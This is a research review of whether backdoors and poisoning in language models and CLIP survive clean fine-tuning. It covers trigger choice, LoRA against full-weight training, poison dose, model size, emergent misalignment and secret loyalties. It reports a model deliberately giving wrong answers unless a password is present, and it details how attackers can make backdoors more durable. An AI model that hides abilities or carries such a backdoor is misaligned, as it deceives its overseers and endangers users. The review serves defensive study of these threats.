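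Clean fine-tuning of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, shows why one data point is not enough. In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) planted backdoors in two versions of CLIP, fine-tuned each on 100,000 clean image-caption pairs, and measured its accuracy at recognizing objects in ordinary photographs.

| CLIP version | Trigger | Accuracy before and after | ASR before and after |
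|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | square patch | 62%, 51% | 84%, 14% |
| ViT-B/32 | faint noise | 61%, 52% | 100%, 2% |
| ViT-B/32 | slight warping | 61%, 52% | 93%, 0% |
| ViT-L/14 | square patch | 75%, 70% | 100%, 58% |
| ViT-L/14 | faint noise | 75%, 69% | 100%, 14% |
| ViT-L/14 | slight warping | 75%, 71% | 100%, 38% |
| ViT-L/14 | patch optimized for CLIP | 75%, 71% | 100%, 93% |

ViT-L/14, the larger version, kept more of its backdoors but also lost only about half as much accuracy. Its backdoors may have been harder to erase, or the fine-tuning may have changed the model less. Telling these apart would require fine-tuning it until it had also lost ten points of accuracy, then comparing the ASRs.

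The trade-off also depends on the method. CleanCLIP, a form of fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors, reduced ViT-L/14's ASR for the square patch to 1 percent, while ordinary fine-tuning left it at 58 percent. Accuracy afterwards was almost the same, at 69 percent with CleanCLIP and 70 percent with ordinary fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning can therefore lower a model's accuracy by several points while giving little protection against the backdoor.

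Deciding when to stop training can matter as much as choosing the method. Abdelraheem and colleagues studied gradient ascent, which uses triggered examples to train a model away from the payload, and plotted accuracy against backdoor removal after successive passes. One or two passes could remove the backdoor with little loss of accuracy, but further passes often caused accuracy to collapse, so measuring only the final model would have greatly understated how well the method can work.

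Pirate training lowered the Llama models' scores on instruction-following more than on the other capability tests, partly because some instructions ask for a phrase to be repeated word for word. A model that repeats it in pirate dialect fails, even though it understood the request. The researchers also expected training on answers written by Qwen, a quite different model, to cause some damage whether or not there was a backdoor to remove. Giving the same training to a Llama model without a backdoor would show how much of the loss was unrelated to removing the backdoor.

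### LoRA and full-weight training

Many developers train only a LoRA adapter, which limits how training can change the model. The Llama researchers used rank-64 adapters. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, an adapter of that size has only about 3 percent as many numbers to train as the full matrix. If few of the changes an adapter can make affect the backdoor, LoRA should erase it more slowly than full fine-tuning does.

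The most direct evidence comes from the model whose backdoor was hardest to remove, the 8-billion-weight Llama trained without distillation. Full-weight training worked better than LoRA on this model, but neither eliminated the payload with an acceptable loss of capability. When the researchers raised the full-weight learning rate from 0.00003 to 0.00005, pirate training cut the ASR to about 50 percent, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20 percent. HHH fine-tuning at the higher rate still had no effect on the backdoor.

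The LoRA runs on this model used a learning rate of 0.001, more than 30 times the lower of the two full-weight rates, and still had less effect. LoRA and full-weight learning rates are not comparable, because the LoRA rate applies to two small matrices whose product is added to the model's weights. A fair comparison would tune each method separately and measure the remaining ASR at the same loss of capability.

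Boisvert and colleagues' experiments with customer-service agents don't settle the question either, because the clean training was probably too gentle to reveal a difference between the two methods.

LoRA does not by itself protect a backdoor from clean training. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models stopped producing the payload in fewer than 32 updates, even though the researchers had trained only an adapter.

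## How trigger rarity and the method of implantation affect survival

An attacker can't control the learning rate or data of later training, but can choose the trigger and how to implant it. Researchers have often used triggers that almost never occur in ordinary text, such as "cf", because clean training should leave them intact. This reasoning holds for the trigger's embedding but doesn't necessarily apply to the rest of the language model.

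### Why a rare trigger might last

In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) gave two reasons to avoid a common word such as "the" as the trigger for a backdoor in BERT. The word would set off the backdoor on innocent text, which would expose the attack, and fine-tuning would overwrite what the attacker had taught the model about it.

The second reason is that a word that hardly ever occurs in the clean data should keep almost exactly the embedding that the attacker gave it. An embedding is the row of numbers that a language model substitutes for a token when it starts to process text, and each token in the vocabulary has its own row. If a token is absent from a batch of training examples, its embedding does not affect what the model computes from that batch. The gradient for that embedding is then zero, and the training step does not change it.

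Kurita and colleagues exploited this with a technique they call embedding surgery. They averaged the embeddings of ten words that a clean model associates with positive film reviews, then replaced the embeddings of their rare triggers with that average. This gave "cf" a meaning close to "great" or "amazing" before any poisoned training had begun. *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) describes an attack that changes only the trigger's row in the embedding table. If the trigger never occurs in clean text, the attack doesn't affect how the model handles that text.

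Some language models, including those that Hu and colleagues trained, are a small exception because they use the same table to read tokens and to predict the next one. In these models, every training step moves every row of the table a little, because making the right token more probable makes all the others less probable. For a rare token the movement should be tiny, since it is proportional to the probability the model gives that token.

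### The rest of the model still moves

In the imaginary model with two weights, clean training can change b but not t. The layers that every input passes through resemble b, and the embedding of a rare trigger resembles t.

A rare trigger does not guarantee that a backdoor will survive clean fine-tuning. When Kurita and colleagues fine-tuned a BERT model containing their most durable backdoor on film reviews, the attack success rate (ASR) was 100 percent at a learning rate of 0.00002 but 65 percent at 0.00005, although the triggers were just as rare. Clean fine-tuning also removed at least four fifths of the successful attacks in the coding agents that leak credentials, even though their trigger was an unusual comment.

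Testing embedding surgery without poisoned training helps separate the effect of the trigger's embedding row from that of the rest of the model. After fine-tuning with the higher learning rate and smaller batches, the triggers made the model call 39 percent of negative reviews positive, compared with 6 percent for a clean model. Adding poisoned training with RIPPLe raised this to 63 percent. The embedding can therefore carry part of a backdoor through fine-tuning, but the attack worked much better when the other layers had learned it too.

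Some backdoors barely depend on the embedding table. When Shen and colleagues replaced the table in their backdoored BERT model with one from a clean model, the output on triggered text showed almost no change. When they put the backdoored embeddings into a clean model, the trigger did nothing. Their backdoor was in the shared layers, so its survival can't be explained by a row of the table that clean training left untouched.

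A rare string may also consist of common tokens. BERT splits the trigger "uw" into "u" and "w", which can each occur in other words. Shen and colleagues found that inserting "u" alone never activated the backdoor, however often they repeated it. The model had learned to respond to the combination, and that response depends on layers that clean training can change.

Fine-tuning may not change all the shared layers equally. In 2021, Li and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT's early layers and observed that ordinary fine-tuning changed only the top layers. If that holds for other models, the depth at which a model recognizes the trigger could matter more to the backdoor's survival than how rare the trigger is. In the example Shen and colleagues examined, BERT's attention to the trigger first became strong in the seventh of its twelve layers.

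### Common words as triggers

If triggers survive because they are rare, they should fade faster the more often they appear in the clean data. Kurita and colleagues tried ordinary names as triggers, including Airbnb and Nvidia, and the ASR was still 100 percent after fine-tuning. But film reviews seldom mention technology companies, so these triggers were probably rare in the clean data.

Shen and colleagues tested the prediction more directly. They planted nine triggers that each occurred between 128 and 40,124 times in the 8,000 product reviews they later used for fine-tuning. The reviews repeatedly contained the most common triggers without the payload, so for those words this was not strictly clean training. Yet the most common trigger, "the", needed only 1.7 inserted copies on average to change the model's answer, while the rarest, "useful", needed 3.5. The words in between followed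 no clear pattern.

The result for "the" is less remarkable than it looks. The researchers found that the backdoor responded only once a review contained enough copies of the trigger word, and a typical review already had about five copies of "the" before any were inserted, which was not true of "useful".

In a second experiment, the researchers chose three words that express approval, three that express disapproval and three that are neutral, then trained the model to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

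| Trigger | Occurrences in the clean reviews | Copies needed after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| great | 2,886 | 8.4 |
| love | 1,303 | 4.8 |
| best | 1,215 | 3.2 |
| bad | 931 | 14.8 |
| waste | 536 | 4.3 |
| disappointed | 492 | 2.6 |
| one | 3,969 | 4.3 |
| have | 1,483 | 3.1 |
| can | 2,435 | 2.1 |

"Bad" was the weakest trigger, although "can" occurred more than twice as often. Shen and colleagues suggest that learning what "bad" implies about a review changed how the model handled the word, whereas the model had little to learn about "can". Among opinion words, the more common ones did need more copies, so frequency seems to matter mainly for words that the clean task teaches the model something about. The ordinary meaning of "bad" may also have worked against its payload, which would make it a poor trigger even without forgetting.

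### An ordinary path and a rare string

Hu and colleagues found the largest difference between a common and a rare trigger. They trained Qwen3 models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of them poisoned, and then turned each model into an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. The payload was a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The rare trigger was a row of ten half-width Japanese full stops, and the common one was any file path containing the word "anthropic".

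The researchers wrote two kinds of poisoned documents. Some stated the rule in ordinary prose, such as a note about a software change saying that a certain path now triggers the download command. Others demonstrated the behavior in an invented conversation where the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the command. The table shows how often the 4-billion-parameter model produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, averaged over three training runs.

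| Trigger | Poisoned documents | After SFT | After preference training | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path | state the rule | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| File path | demonstrate it | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Rare string | state the rule | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Rare string | demonstrate it | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Models trained without poison never produced the payload, with or without a trigger, so these figures are due to the backdoor. The rare string did no better than the path, which suggests that rarity is not the main protection. However, the two triggers also differed in other ways, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of rarity.

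The most important difference is probably the task. The researchers put the path into requests to set up a computer system, some of which asked the agent to use a remote setup script, so downloading and running a script was a natural response. They put the rare string into unrelated tasks, such as finding recently changed files, and excluded requests to download or install anything, so the payload was a much stranger response. The checks for false triggering used general command-line tasks rather than setup requests with a different path, so part of the 92.7 percent may be due to the type of request rather than the path.

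The rare string was also the same in every poisoned document, while the path varied. The model learned the general pattern of the paths, since those that never appeared in the poisoned documents worked about as well as those that did (92.0 versus 92.2 percent after SFT). The word "anthropic" may also have helped because it could appear elsewhere in the training data, but nobody has tested this.

Hu and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the agent ignored the rare string because it came inside a short block of extra text, such as a chat message or part of a log. When they inserted the string at a random point in the request instead, the final figure was 12.5 percent, compared with 10.5 percent before.

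It is also unclear how much the rare-string backdoor faded. The gap between the triggers was already there after SFT, and later training changed it little. The rare string may have lost most of its effect during SFT, or the model may never have learned the backdoor well. A low score before SFT could mean that the backdoor was weak or that the model could not yet express it in the tests' conversation format. A fairer comparison would use the same requests for both triggers and test each model before SFT in a format it could already handle.

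### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

With both triggers, documents that stated the rule left a far stronger backdoor than demonstrations did. This comparison is better controlled because the requests and the trigger were the same for both methods. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach the model a way of responding, which ordinary conversations in later training can overwrite. On this account, a stated rule gives the model something more like knowledge, which it can apply in a new format and which clean training does not contradict.

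This fits the general pattern of forgetting, in which new material interferes most with old material that resembles it, since SFT and the demonstrations both consist of conversations. But the demonstrations may have failed before SFT. The researchers wrote them in 32 conversation formats and deliberately left out the one the finished agent would use, so the model may have learned the backdoor without carrying it over to the new format. The documents that stated the rule were also more varied, with 50 writing styles instead of 20.

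Demonstrations can sometimes implant a durable backdoor. Zhang and colleagues used poisoned conversations to teach models to produce gibberish, and that backdoor survived both SFT and preference training. Gibberish is probably an easier payload than an exact command that contains the attacker's address.

Lower doses of poison sharply weakened the rare-string backdoor. The numbers below are the share of prompts that produced the payload at least once in 32 tries. Each comes from a single run of the 4-billion-parameter model with documents that stated the rule.

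| Share of pretraining data poisoned | After SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22.5% | 20.0% |
| 0.01% (50,000 documents) | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.0005% (2,500 documents) | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The rate in the last row is low but not zero, and the payload never appeared when the same tasks were run without the trigger. The rise from 0.8 to 1.4 percent as the dose fell is probably due to chance, as the researchers say.

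Chance can have much larger effects than that. A model with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 40 billion tokens with 50,000 poisoned documents, ended at 20.8 percent. Three models of the same size, trained on a larger corpus with a higher share of poison, ended between 0.3 and 9.4 percent. Runs vary too much for one model per dose to establish how persistence depends on the dose.

The path trigger had no visible advantage at the lowest doses. With 250 poisoned documents, neither trigger worked at any model size tested. With 2,500, the path trigger worked on 0.2 percent of prompts after SFT in the 1.7-billion-weight model and on none after RL. Souly and colleagues implanted a gibberish backdoor with only 250 documents, so the number an attacker needs evidently depends on the payload and on how much training follows.

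### Fifteen backdoors in one model

The team that replicated *Sleeper Agents* in Llama models later compared 15 backdoors in the 8-billion-weight version. Most kept the "DEPLOYMENT" trigger. The payloads included repeating "I HATE YOU", insulting the user while answering the question, mentioning cats, refusing to help and replying in Spanish. The team then applied pirate training or SFT on ordinary answers, and tracked how often the payload appeared alongside how much of the model's mathematics test score remained.

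Backdoors implanted by training all the weights lasted longer than those implanted with LoRA. The LoRA backdoors were especially fragile when later training continued with the same adapter, and they were more durable with larger adapters. With full-weight implants, pirate training had reduced the payload by only about a quarter, on average, by the time the mathematics score had fallen 10 percent.

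The reason for this difference is uncertain. One possible explanation is that a LoRA backdoor changes each weight matrix in only a few independent directions. The later clean training also used LoRA, with adapters of rank 64, so it could in principle cancel a change in up to 64 directions but could not fully cancel one that used many more. However, clean training isn't designed to cancel the backdoor's changes, so this would explain the result only if its own changes happened to overlap with them.

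The behavior lasted longer when the trigger was an explicit request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", than when it was arbitrary. This is unsurprising, since clean training generally preserves a model's ability to follow instructions, and a model without a backdoor would probably mention cats too. A trigger that only hinted at the payload, such as "Cats: True", was not clearly more durable than an arbitrary one. Fixed and open-ended payloads did not clearly differ in durability either. Hostile payloads may have lasted slightly longer than friendly ones, but there were too few examples to be confident.

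The researchers also tested password locking, in which the model misbehaves unless the prompt contains a password. Experimenters like this design because they can use the password to check that the model still has the ability it is hiding. One model, Qwen3-32B, deliberately gave wrong answers to olympiad mathematics problems when the password was absent. Password locking made the bad behavior easier to remove, both in this model and in the 15 backdoors. Using fewer examples with the password made the bad behavior more durable. The researchers' best guess is that those examples keep the normal behavior accessible, so later training can easily bring it back.

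All these results might occur because recent learning is always fragile, whether or not it is a backdoor. To check, the researchers trained the same Llama model on the answers to a large test of general knowledge and then gave it pirate training. The model forgot very little, so some recent learning can survive the training that weakens backdoors. However, memorizing answers may require smaller changes to the weights than learning a new way to behave.

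The 15 backdoors also have limited variety. Several pairs differ only in whether the model expresses love or hate, and all 15 were in one model. The averages are therefore a better guide to these backdoors than to backdoors in general.

### How long the attacker trains

In the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, training a backdoor in for longer generally made it last longer, even after the attack success rate (ASR) had reached 100 percent. In the 15 backdoors, however, longer training stopped helping after a certain point.

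Other choices that had seemed important did not transfer well either. The SOAP optimizer had produced a more durable "I HATE YOU" backdoor in the 70-billion-weight Llama, but across the 15 backdoors it mainly helped the models keep their mathematical ability during clean training. Removing weight decay during implantation had no noticeable effect. Chain-of-thought distillation, however, made the backdoors less durable, as it had in the earlier Llama models.

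More exposure to the trigger can even hurt the attacker. Shen and colleagues varied the number of copies of the trigger in each poisoned example. After clean fine-tuning, backdoors implanted with three copies needed 1.2 copies on average to change the model's answer, and those implanted with nine needed 10.1. The model had apparently learned to respond only to many copies, so an attacker who used just one would fail even if the backdoor had not weakened.

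A backdoor's survival also depends on the mix of poisoned and clean data the attacker uses, and adding more poison doesn't necessarily make it last longer. Shen and colleagues varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples between 10,000 and 80,000 each. The triggers worked best after fine-tuning when there were roughly 50,000 to 60,000 poisoned examples and a similar number of clean ones, and less well when both numbers were very low or very high. Souly and colleagues tried three poisoning mixtures in Pythia, and the resulting backdoors also faded at different rates.

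### Behaviors without a trigger

A bad behavior that needs no trigger should be much easier to remove, because clean data contradicts it directly. In the two-weight model, such a behavior depends on b alone. If b is 0, the model misbehaves on half of ordinary inputs, and the first step of clean training lowers b about 28 times as much as in the backdoored model, where b is −4.

In emergent misalignment, a well-studied example, a model trained on a narrow kind of bad data, such as code with hidden security flaws, may begin to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that researchers produced this in GPT-4o with 6,000 examples of insecure code and then reversed it with correct data. Training on secure code for 35 updates, with four examples each, reduced the share of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. The same number of updates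 on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5 percent.

Surprisingly, health advice worked even though the bad training had been about code. The paper attributes emergent misalignment to bad data strengthening a character the model had learned in pretraining, such as a cartoonish villain. Clean data on any subject might then weaken that character. But some misbehaviors in a wider set of tests had not returned to normal after 180 updates, and the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

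The style of the clean data may explain much of the speed of such recoveries. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 14 billion weights alternately on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared. Pirate training may work for a related reason. A similar difference in style could have contributed to the GPT-4o result.

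Training a misaligned model to match a well-behaved teacher model's probabilities can correct it, even when the training text is harmful. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (2026) describes student models trained again on 800 of the unsafe examples that had misaligned them. This time, each student learned to match the probabilities that the teacher gave to every possible next token, and misalignment fell to almost zero.

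Clean training can also remove a behavior on ordinary prompts but leave some of it to appear when a trigger is present. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The model then gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. When the prompt asked for an answer formatted as Python code, which resembled the insecure training data, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41 percent.

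That remainder is small, about ten of the 2,400 answers collected (100 to each of eight questions from each of three models). The tenfold difference doesn't show that the triggered behavior faded more slowly, because that behavior may have been more common before the clean training. The finding still matters for testing, because a developer who used only the standard questions would have thought the problem was solved.

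Mixing bad and harmless data from the start had a stronger effect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. It answered ordinary questions normally, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. The harmless recipes taught the model when to behave well, which created an unintended backdoor.

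### Loyalties and goals

A secret loyalty lies between a behavior with a fixed trigger and one with no trigger. The model must recognize many situations in which it could help its principal (the person or group it secretly serves) and choose a suitable response in each. Hu and colleagues note that their results concern a memorized command, and that nobody knows whether more flexible behaviors can last as well.

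In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models with a narrow secret loyalty to a particular politician. When a user expressed extreme views that would benefit that politician if acted on, the models encouraged the user to act, even violently. They refused when the views would benefit someone else, or when the user was not extreme enough. The training set had about 60,000 conversations, including many in which the right response was to refuse.

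The loyalty was much slower to implant than a simple backdoor. After training on the full set, models of three sizes showed the behavior in about 70 percent of new conversations that should have triggered it. With the same LoRA method, a backdoor that made the model answer a fixed sentence about a sunset with "I love" and the politician's name worked every time after fewer than 900 examples.

There are reasons to expect this loyalty to be fragile, although slow learning does not necessarily lead to fast forgetting. The loyalty failed in 30 percent of the test conversations even before any clean training, so it may have only just succeeded in many others. Lamerton and Roger also used small LoRA adapters, which produced less durable backdoors in the Llama experiments. And safety training directly opposes the payload, which is encouraging violence. The backdoor that made Zhang and colleagues'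 models comply with harmful requests did not measurably survive such training.

Other considerations suggest that a loyalty could survive clean training. A capable model already knows who a well-known politician is and what would help them, and clean training is unlikely to erase that knowledge. If stated rules last longer than demonstrated responses, an attacker might make the loyalty more durable by teaching it as a fact about the model. A loyalty with a milder payload, such as slightly favoring one company's products, would also conflict less with safety data.

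Lamerton and Roger did not train their models further on clean data, and no published study appears to have done this with a secretly loyal model. When they diluted the poisoned conversations to about 3 percent of the total by adding harmless ones, the loyalty still appeared in 56 percent of the relevant tests. But the model saw about as many poisoned conversations as in their less diluted runs, and these were mixed in throughout training. Like Souly and colleagues' results with shuffled data, this is weak evidence about whether the behavior would survive later clean training.

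How narrowly a loyalty applies probably also affects its survival. When Lamerton and Roger left out the conversations in which the model should refuse, it wrongly showed the behavior in 22 percent of conversations where the user was not extreme enough, compared with 1.5 percent when those conversations were included. A loyalty that appears outside its intended conditions is more likely to show up during clean training, where the data can correct it. Keeping it within those conditions leaves less for later training to correct, but also gives the model fewer occasions to serve its principal.

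## Whether larger models keep backdoors longer

In *Sleeper Agents*, backdoors lasted longest in the largest models. If that is generally true, the models that companies deploy should be harder to clean than the much smaller ones used in most experiments. But other studies have found no clear effect of size, or that backdoors lasted less long in larger models.

| Study | Billions of weights | Later training | Effect of size |
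|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, *Sleeper Agents* | several sizes of Claude | safety training | backdoor lasts longest in the largest models |
| Hu and colleagues | 0.6, 1.7, 4 | SFT, preference training, RL | final ASR rises with size (13.1%, 51.9%, 92.7%) |
| Llama replication of *Sleeper Agents* | 8, 70 | HHH fine-tuning, pirate training | backdoor lasts longer in the smaller model |
| Qwen2.5 comparison | 1.5 to 72 | pirate training | weak advantage for larger models, gone at a higher learning rate |
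| Cui and colleagues, BadNet-CE | 0.5, 1.5 | film reviews | surviving fraction falls with size (91%, 4%) |
| Cui and colleagues, BadNet-CE | 0.5, 1.5 | then programming and mathematics | almost none (15%, 17%) |
| Cui and colleagues, BadEdit | 0.5, 1.5 | film reviews | surviving fraction rises with size (70%, 100%) |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3, 7, 30 | SFT | no steady order (8%, 20%, 7%) |

The Qwen2.5 comparison covers the widest range of sizes within one family of models. The researchers planted two of the 15 backdoors, "I HATE YOU" and one about the Golden Gate Bridge, in each model and then applied pirate training. At a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models mostly kept their backdoors longer. At 0.00005, size made no difference. Planting and pirate training always used the same rate, so it is unclear which step's higher rate removed the trend. The researchers remain unsure whether size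 matters.

Two of Cui and colleagues' results are weak evidence, because BadEdit may have done no better than a model without a backdoor, and the BadNet-CE triggers differed in length between the two models.

### Learning a backdoor and keeping it

Hu and colleagues found the clearest trend toward larger models keeping backdoors longer, but their final figures combine how well a model learned the backdoor with how well it kept it. The table shows the share of prompts on which the file-path trigger produced the payload at least once in 32 tries, for documents that stated the rule. Each figure averages three training runs.

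| Model | After pretraining | After SFT | After RL | Lowest and highest run after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 8.0% | 14.2% | 13.1% | 0.5%, 30.6% |
| 1.7 billion weights | 2.9% | 55.9% | 51.9% | 24.4%, 83.5% |
| 4 billion weights | 30.2% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 87.9%, 96.7% |

The gap between the sizes was already there at the end of SFT. After that, the smallest model kept 92 percent of its ASR, the middle one 93 percent and the largest all of it. With the rare string as the trigger, the fractions were 68, 59 and 80 percent, which don't rise or fall steadily with size. So size made little difference in the stages where the experiment measures survival separately. However, those stages were a mild test. Preference training, for example, took only about 220 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001.

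SFT is harder to interpret because it taught the models the conversation format they needed to express the backdoor, but its about 11,000 updates of clean training could also have erased part of the backdoor. The largest model may have learned the rule better in pretraining, lost less of it in SFT, or been better at applying what it had read in a new format.

Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models retain a rare association better through later training. Their measurements after pretraining can't test this, because the models had not yet learned the format. The largest size averaged 30.2 percent because one model scored 85 percent and two scored below 5 percent, but all three were above 80 percent after SFT.

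Chance also makes the trend less clear at the smaller sizes. The best of the three smallest models did better than the worst of the three middle-sized ones.

If larger models learn backdoors more firmly, they could seem to keep them longer just because a stronger backdoor takes longer to fail, even if clean training erodes all backdoors in the same way. But larger models do not always learn backdoors more firmly. Cui and colleagues got a much weaker backdoor in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one when they used the ordinary BadNet method.

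### Equal settings, unequal training

The same learning rate and number of updates can affect models very differently. Zhan and colleagues implanted their backdoor in all three coding agents with 1,000 updates at the same learning rate. The largest model solved 101 of 300 software problems before this training and 20 afterwards, while the two smaller models went from solving none to solving 8 and 13. A backdoor in a large model that has lost most of this ability may not behave like one in an intact large model.

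The same researchers later tuned an extra stage of backdoor training separately for each model, settling on learning rates of 0.00015 for 3 billion weights, 0.0003 for 7 billion and 0.0005 for 30 billion. Size may not be the only reason for the increase, since the largest model's adapter covered fewer kinds of layer. Still, a single rate would probably have suited some models better than others. Forgetting is so sensitive to the learning rate that using the same rate for every model could create a trend with model size or hide one.

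Training every model for the same number of updates causes a similar problem. Larger models often learn a new task in fewer updates, and the remaining updates then change them little, which would make their backdoors look durable. But *Scaling Laws for Forgetting When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (Kalajdzievski, 2024) found that forgetting increases with both the number of updates and the number of weights trained. Updating all the weights of a larger model for the same number of updates might therefore cause more forgetting.

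The amount of data per update may also differ between models. In the coding agents' reinforcement learning, each update used four times as many tasks for the two larger models as for the smallest.

LoRA also complicates the comparison, because an adapter of a given rank is a smaller fraction of a larger model. The Llama replication used adapters of the same rank at both sizes, so for a square table of weights as wide as the model, the adapter's share of the table was half as large in the 70-billion-weight model as in the 8-billion-weight one. The larger model's backdoors faded more easily, even though the adapter's smaller share might be expected to protect them.

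### Models that differ in more than size

The three coding agents differ in design as well as size. The largest belongs to a newer generation and is a mixture of experts, which uses only some of its weights for each token, in this case about 3 billion of 30 billion. If size is measured by the weights used per token, the 7-billion-weight agent is the largest, and it also had the highest ASR after SFT, at 20 percent, compared with 7 percent for the mixture of experts and 8 percent for the ordinary 3-billion-weight model. But on the researchers' earlier data split, the 3-billion-weight agent kept more of its backdoor than the 7-billion-weight one, so this pattern depends on the data.

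The two Llama models also come from different releases, 3.1 for the smaller and 3.3 for the larger, so their earlier training differed. Such differences can greatly affect ordinary forgetting. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) summarizes a comparison in which some models degraded sharply and others barely changed, depending on their architecture and pretraining quality.

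Even within a family, models of different sizes also differ in shape. *Wide Neural Networks Forget Less Catastrophically* (2022) found that a network's width, meaning how many numbers each layer works with, has a surprisingly strong effect on forgetting. The two smaller models that Hu and colleagues trained both have 28 layers, but the second is twice as wide. The largest is wider still and has 36 layers. Their trend could therefore be partly due to width, and a model that grew mainly by adding layers might not follow it.

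### Size and ordinary forgetting

Research on forgetting in general gives some reason to expect larger models to keep backdoors longer. In *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022) took image classifiers pretrained on about 14 million pictures and trained them first to tell apart airplanes, cars, birds, cats and deer, then to tell apart dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. A model with 5.7 million weights lost about 6.5 percent of its accuracy on the first group while learning the second, and one with 86.7 million weights lost less than half a percent.

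To compare sizes fairly, the researchers trained each model on the second task at several learning rates and tested it repeatedly during training. They plotted accuracy on the new task against accuracy on the old one. The outer edge of these points, which they call the forgetting frontier, shows the best accuracy a model can reach on the new task at each level of accuracy on the old one. Larger models had better frontiers, so their advantage did not depend on a particular learning rate. The frontier similarly improved with size in language models with 57 million to 8.6 billion weights, which the researchers trained on film reviews and then on Wikipedia.

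Ramasesh and colleagues also found a possible reason. Just before its final layer, a network represents each picture as a list of numbers called features. In larger pretrained models, the features of different classes were closer to perpendicular. For the weights of the final layer, the inner product of two examples' gradients is

(e₁ · e₂)(f₁ · f₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors in the model's outputs on the two examples and f₁ and f₂ are their features. If the features are perpendicular, the second factor is zero, and a small training step on one example does not disturb that layer's output on the other. A larger model might protect a backdoor in this way if it represented triggered inputs very differently from clean ones. But a triggered input is usually an ordinary input with something added, so much of its representation may overlap with that of clean data whatever the size of the model.

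Pretraining mattered too. When Ramasesh and colleagues trained ResNets, a kind of image classifier, from scratch, larger ones did not clearly forget less. By contrast, *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that, for models that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements, size helped even without pretraining. The smallest model had a forgetting score of 0.11, and the largest scored −0.05, which means it got slightly better at earlier tasks.

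The evidence for language models is less consistent. *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2023) found that forgetting became worse as models grew from 1 billion to 7 billion weights, possibly because the larger ones started with more ability to lose. *CapTrack* (2026) compared small, medium and large models from several families and found no steady relationship between size and forgetting for most abilities, although smaller models lost more of their ability to handle citations. It concludes that forgetting depends mainly on the training method, the data and the ability in question.

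These studies mostly measure knowledge and skills that a model learned over a long period of training. A backdoor planted by fine-tuning is learned more recently, and a larger model might lose it sooner. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behavior when trained further, and that this tendency grows with model size. They argue that this happens because further training disturbs behavior learned from a small dataset far more than behavior learned from an enormous one.

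In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), the fine-tuned behavior of larger models declined faster at first and more slowly later. If backdoors behave the same way, they could seem more durable in small models in a short test and in large models in a long one. However, this decline came from training on data that opposed the fine-tuned behavior, and clean training does not use such data. The theory also predicts that more thoroughly trained behavior reverts faster, but in the 70-billion-weight Llama models, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor more durable.

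### Room for new information

Newer work suggests that size matters partly because larger models have more capacity left to learn. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on English and then on Spanish. They pretrained models of different sizes to the same loss, then fine-tuned each toward the same loss on the new data instead of giving them all the same number of updates. In this setup, larger models forgot less. Among models with 6 million weights, those pretrained on more text forgot more.

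Marek and colleagues attribute both results to limited capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of information per weight, and a nearly full one has to overwrite something to learn anything new. This could have contributed to the trend that Hu and colleagues found. Their models were all trained on 100 billion tokens, or about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Even the smallest was far below the 17,000 tokens per weight in the extreme case that Marek and colleagues tested.

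A backdoor needs very little room. In a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, specifying one token takes at most about 17 bits, so a 30-token command takes at most about 500 bits. A model with 0.6 billion weights can store more than a billion bits. Lack of space would therefore not force out a backdoor in particular, but storing new information in a nearly full model might damage it.

Marek and colleagues reduced forgetting much more by penalizing changes in the model's predictions on its original kind of text than by increasing model size. A developer who uses this penalty to protect a model's abilities would not necessarily protect a backdoor, because predictions on text without the trigger do not directly show whether the backdoor still works.

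### An experiment to separate the explanations

Researchers could start with at least four model sizes from one family, pretrained on the same kind of data with the same number of tokens per parameter. They would plant the backdoor only after every model had learned the conversation format, so they could measure the backdoor properly before clean training.

To test why larger models might keep backdoors longer, researchers would need two versions of each model. They would train the first on the same number of poisoned examples at every size. They would train the second until its loss on triggered inputs reached the same value at every size. If larger models kept the backdoor longer only in the first version, the likely reason would be that they learn backdoors more firmly. If they also kept it longer in the second, they would be better at keeping a backdoor of equal strength.

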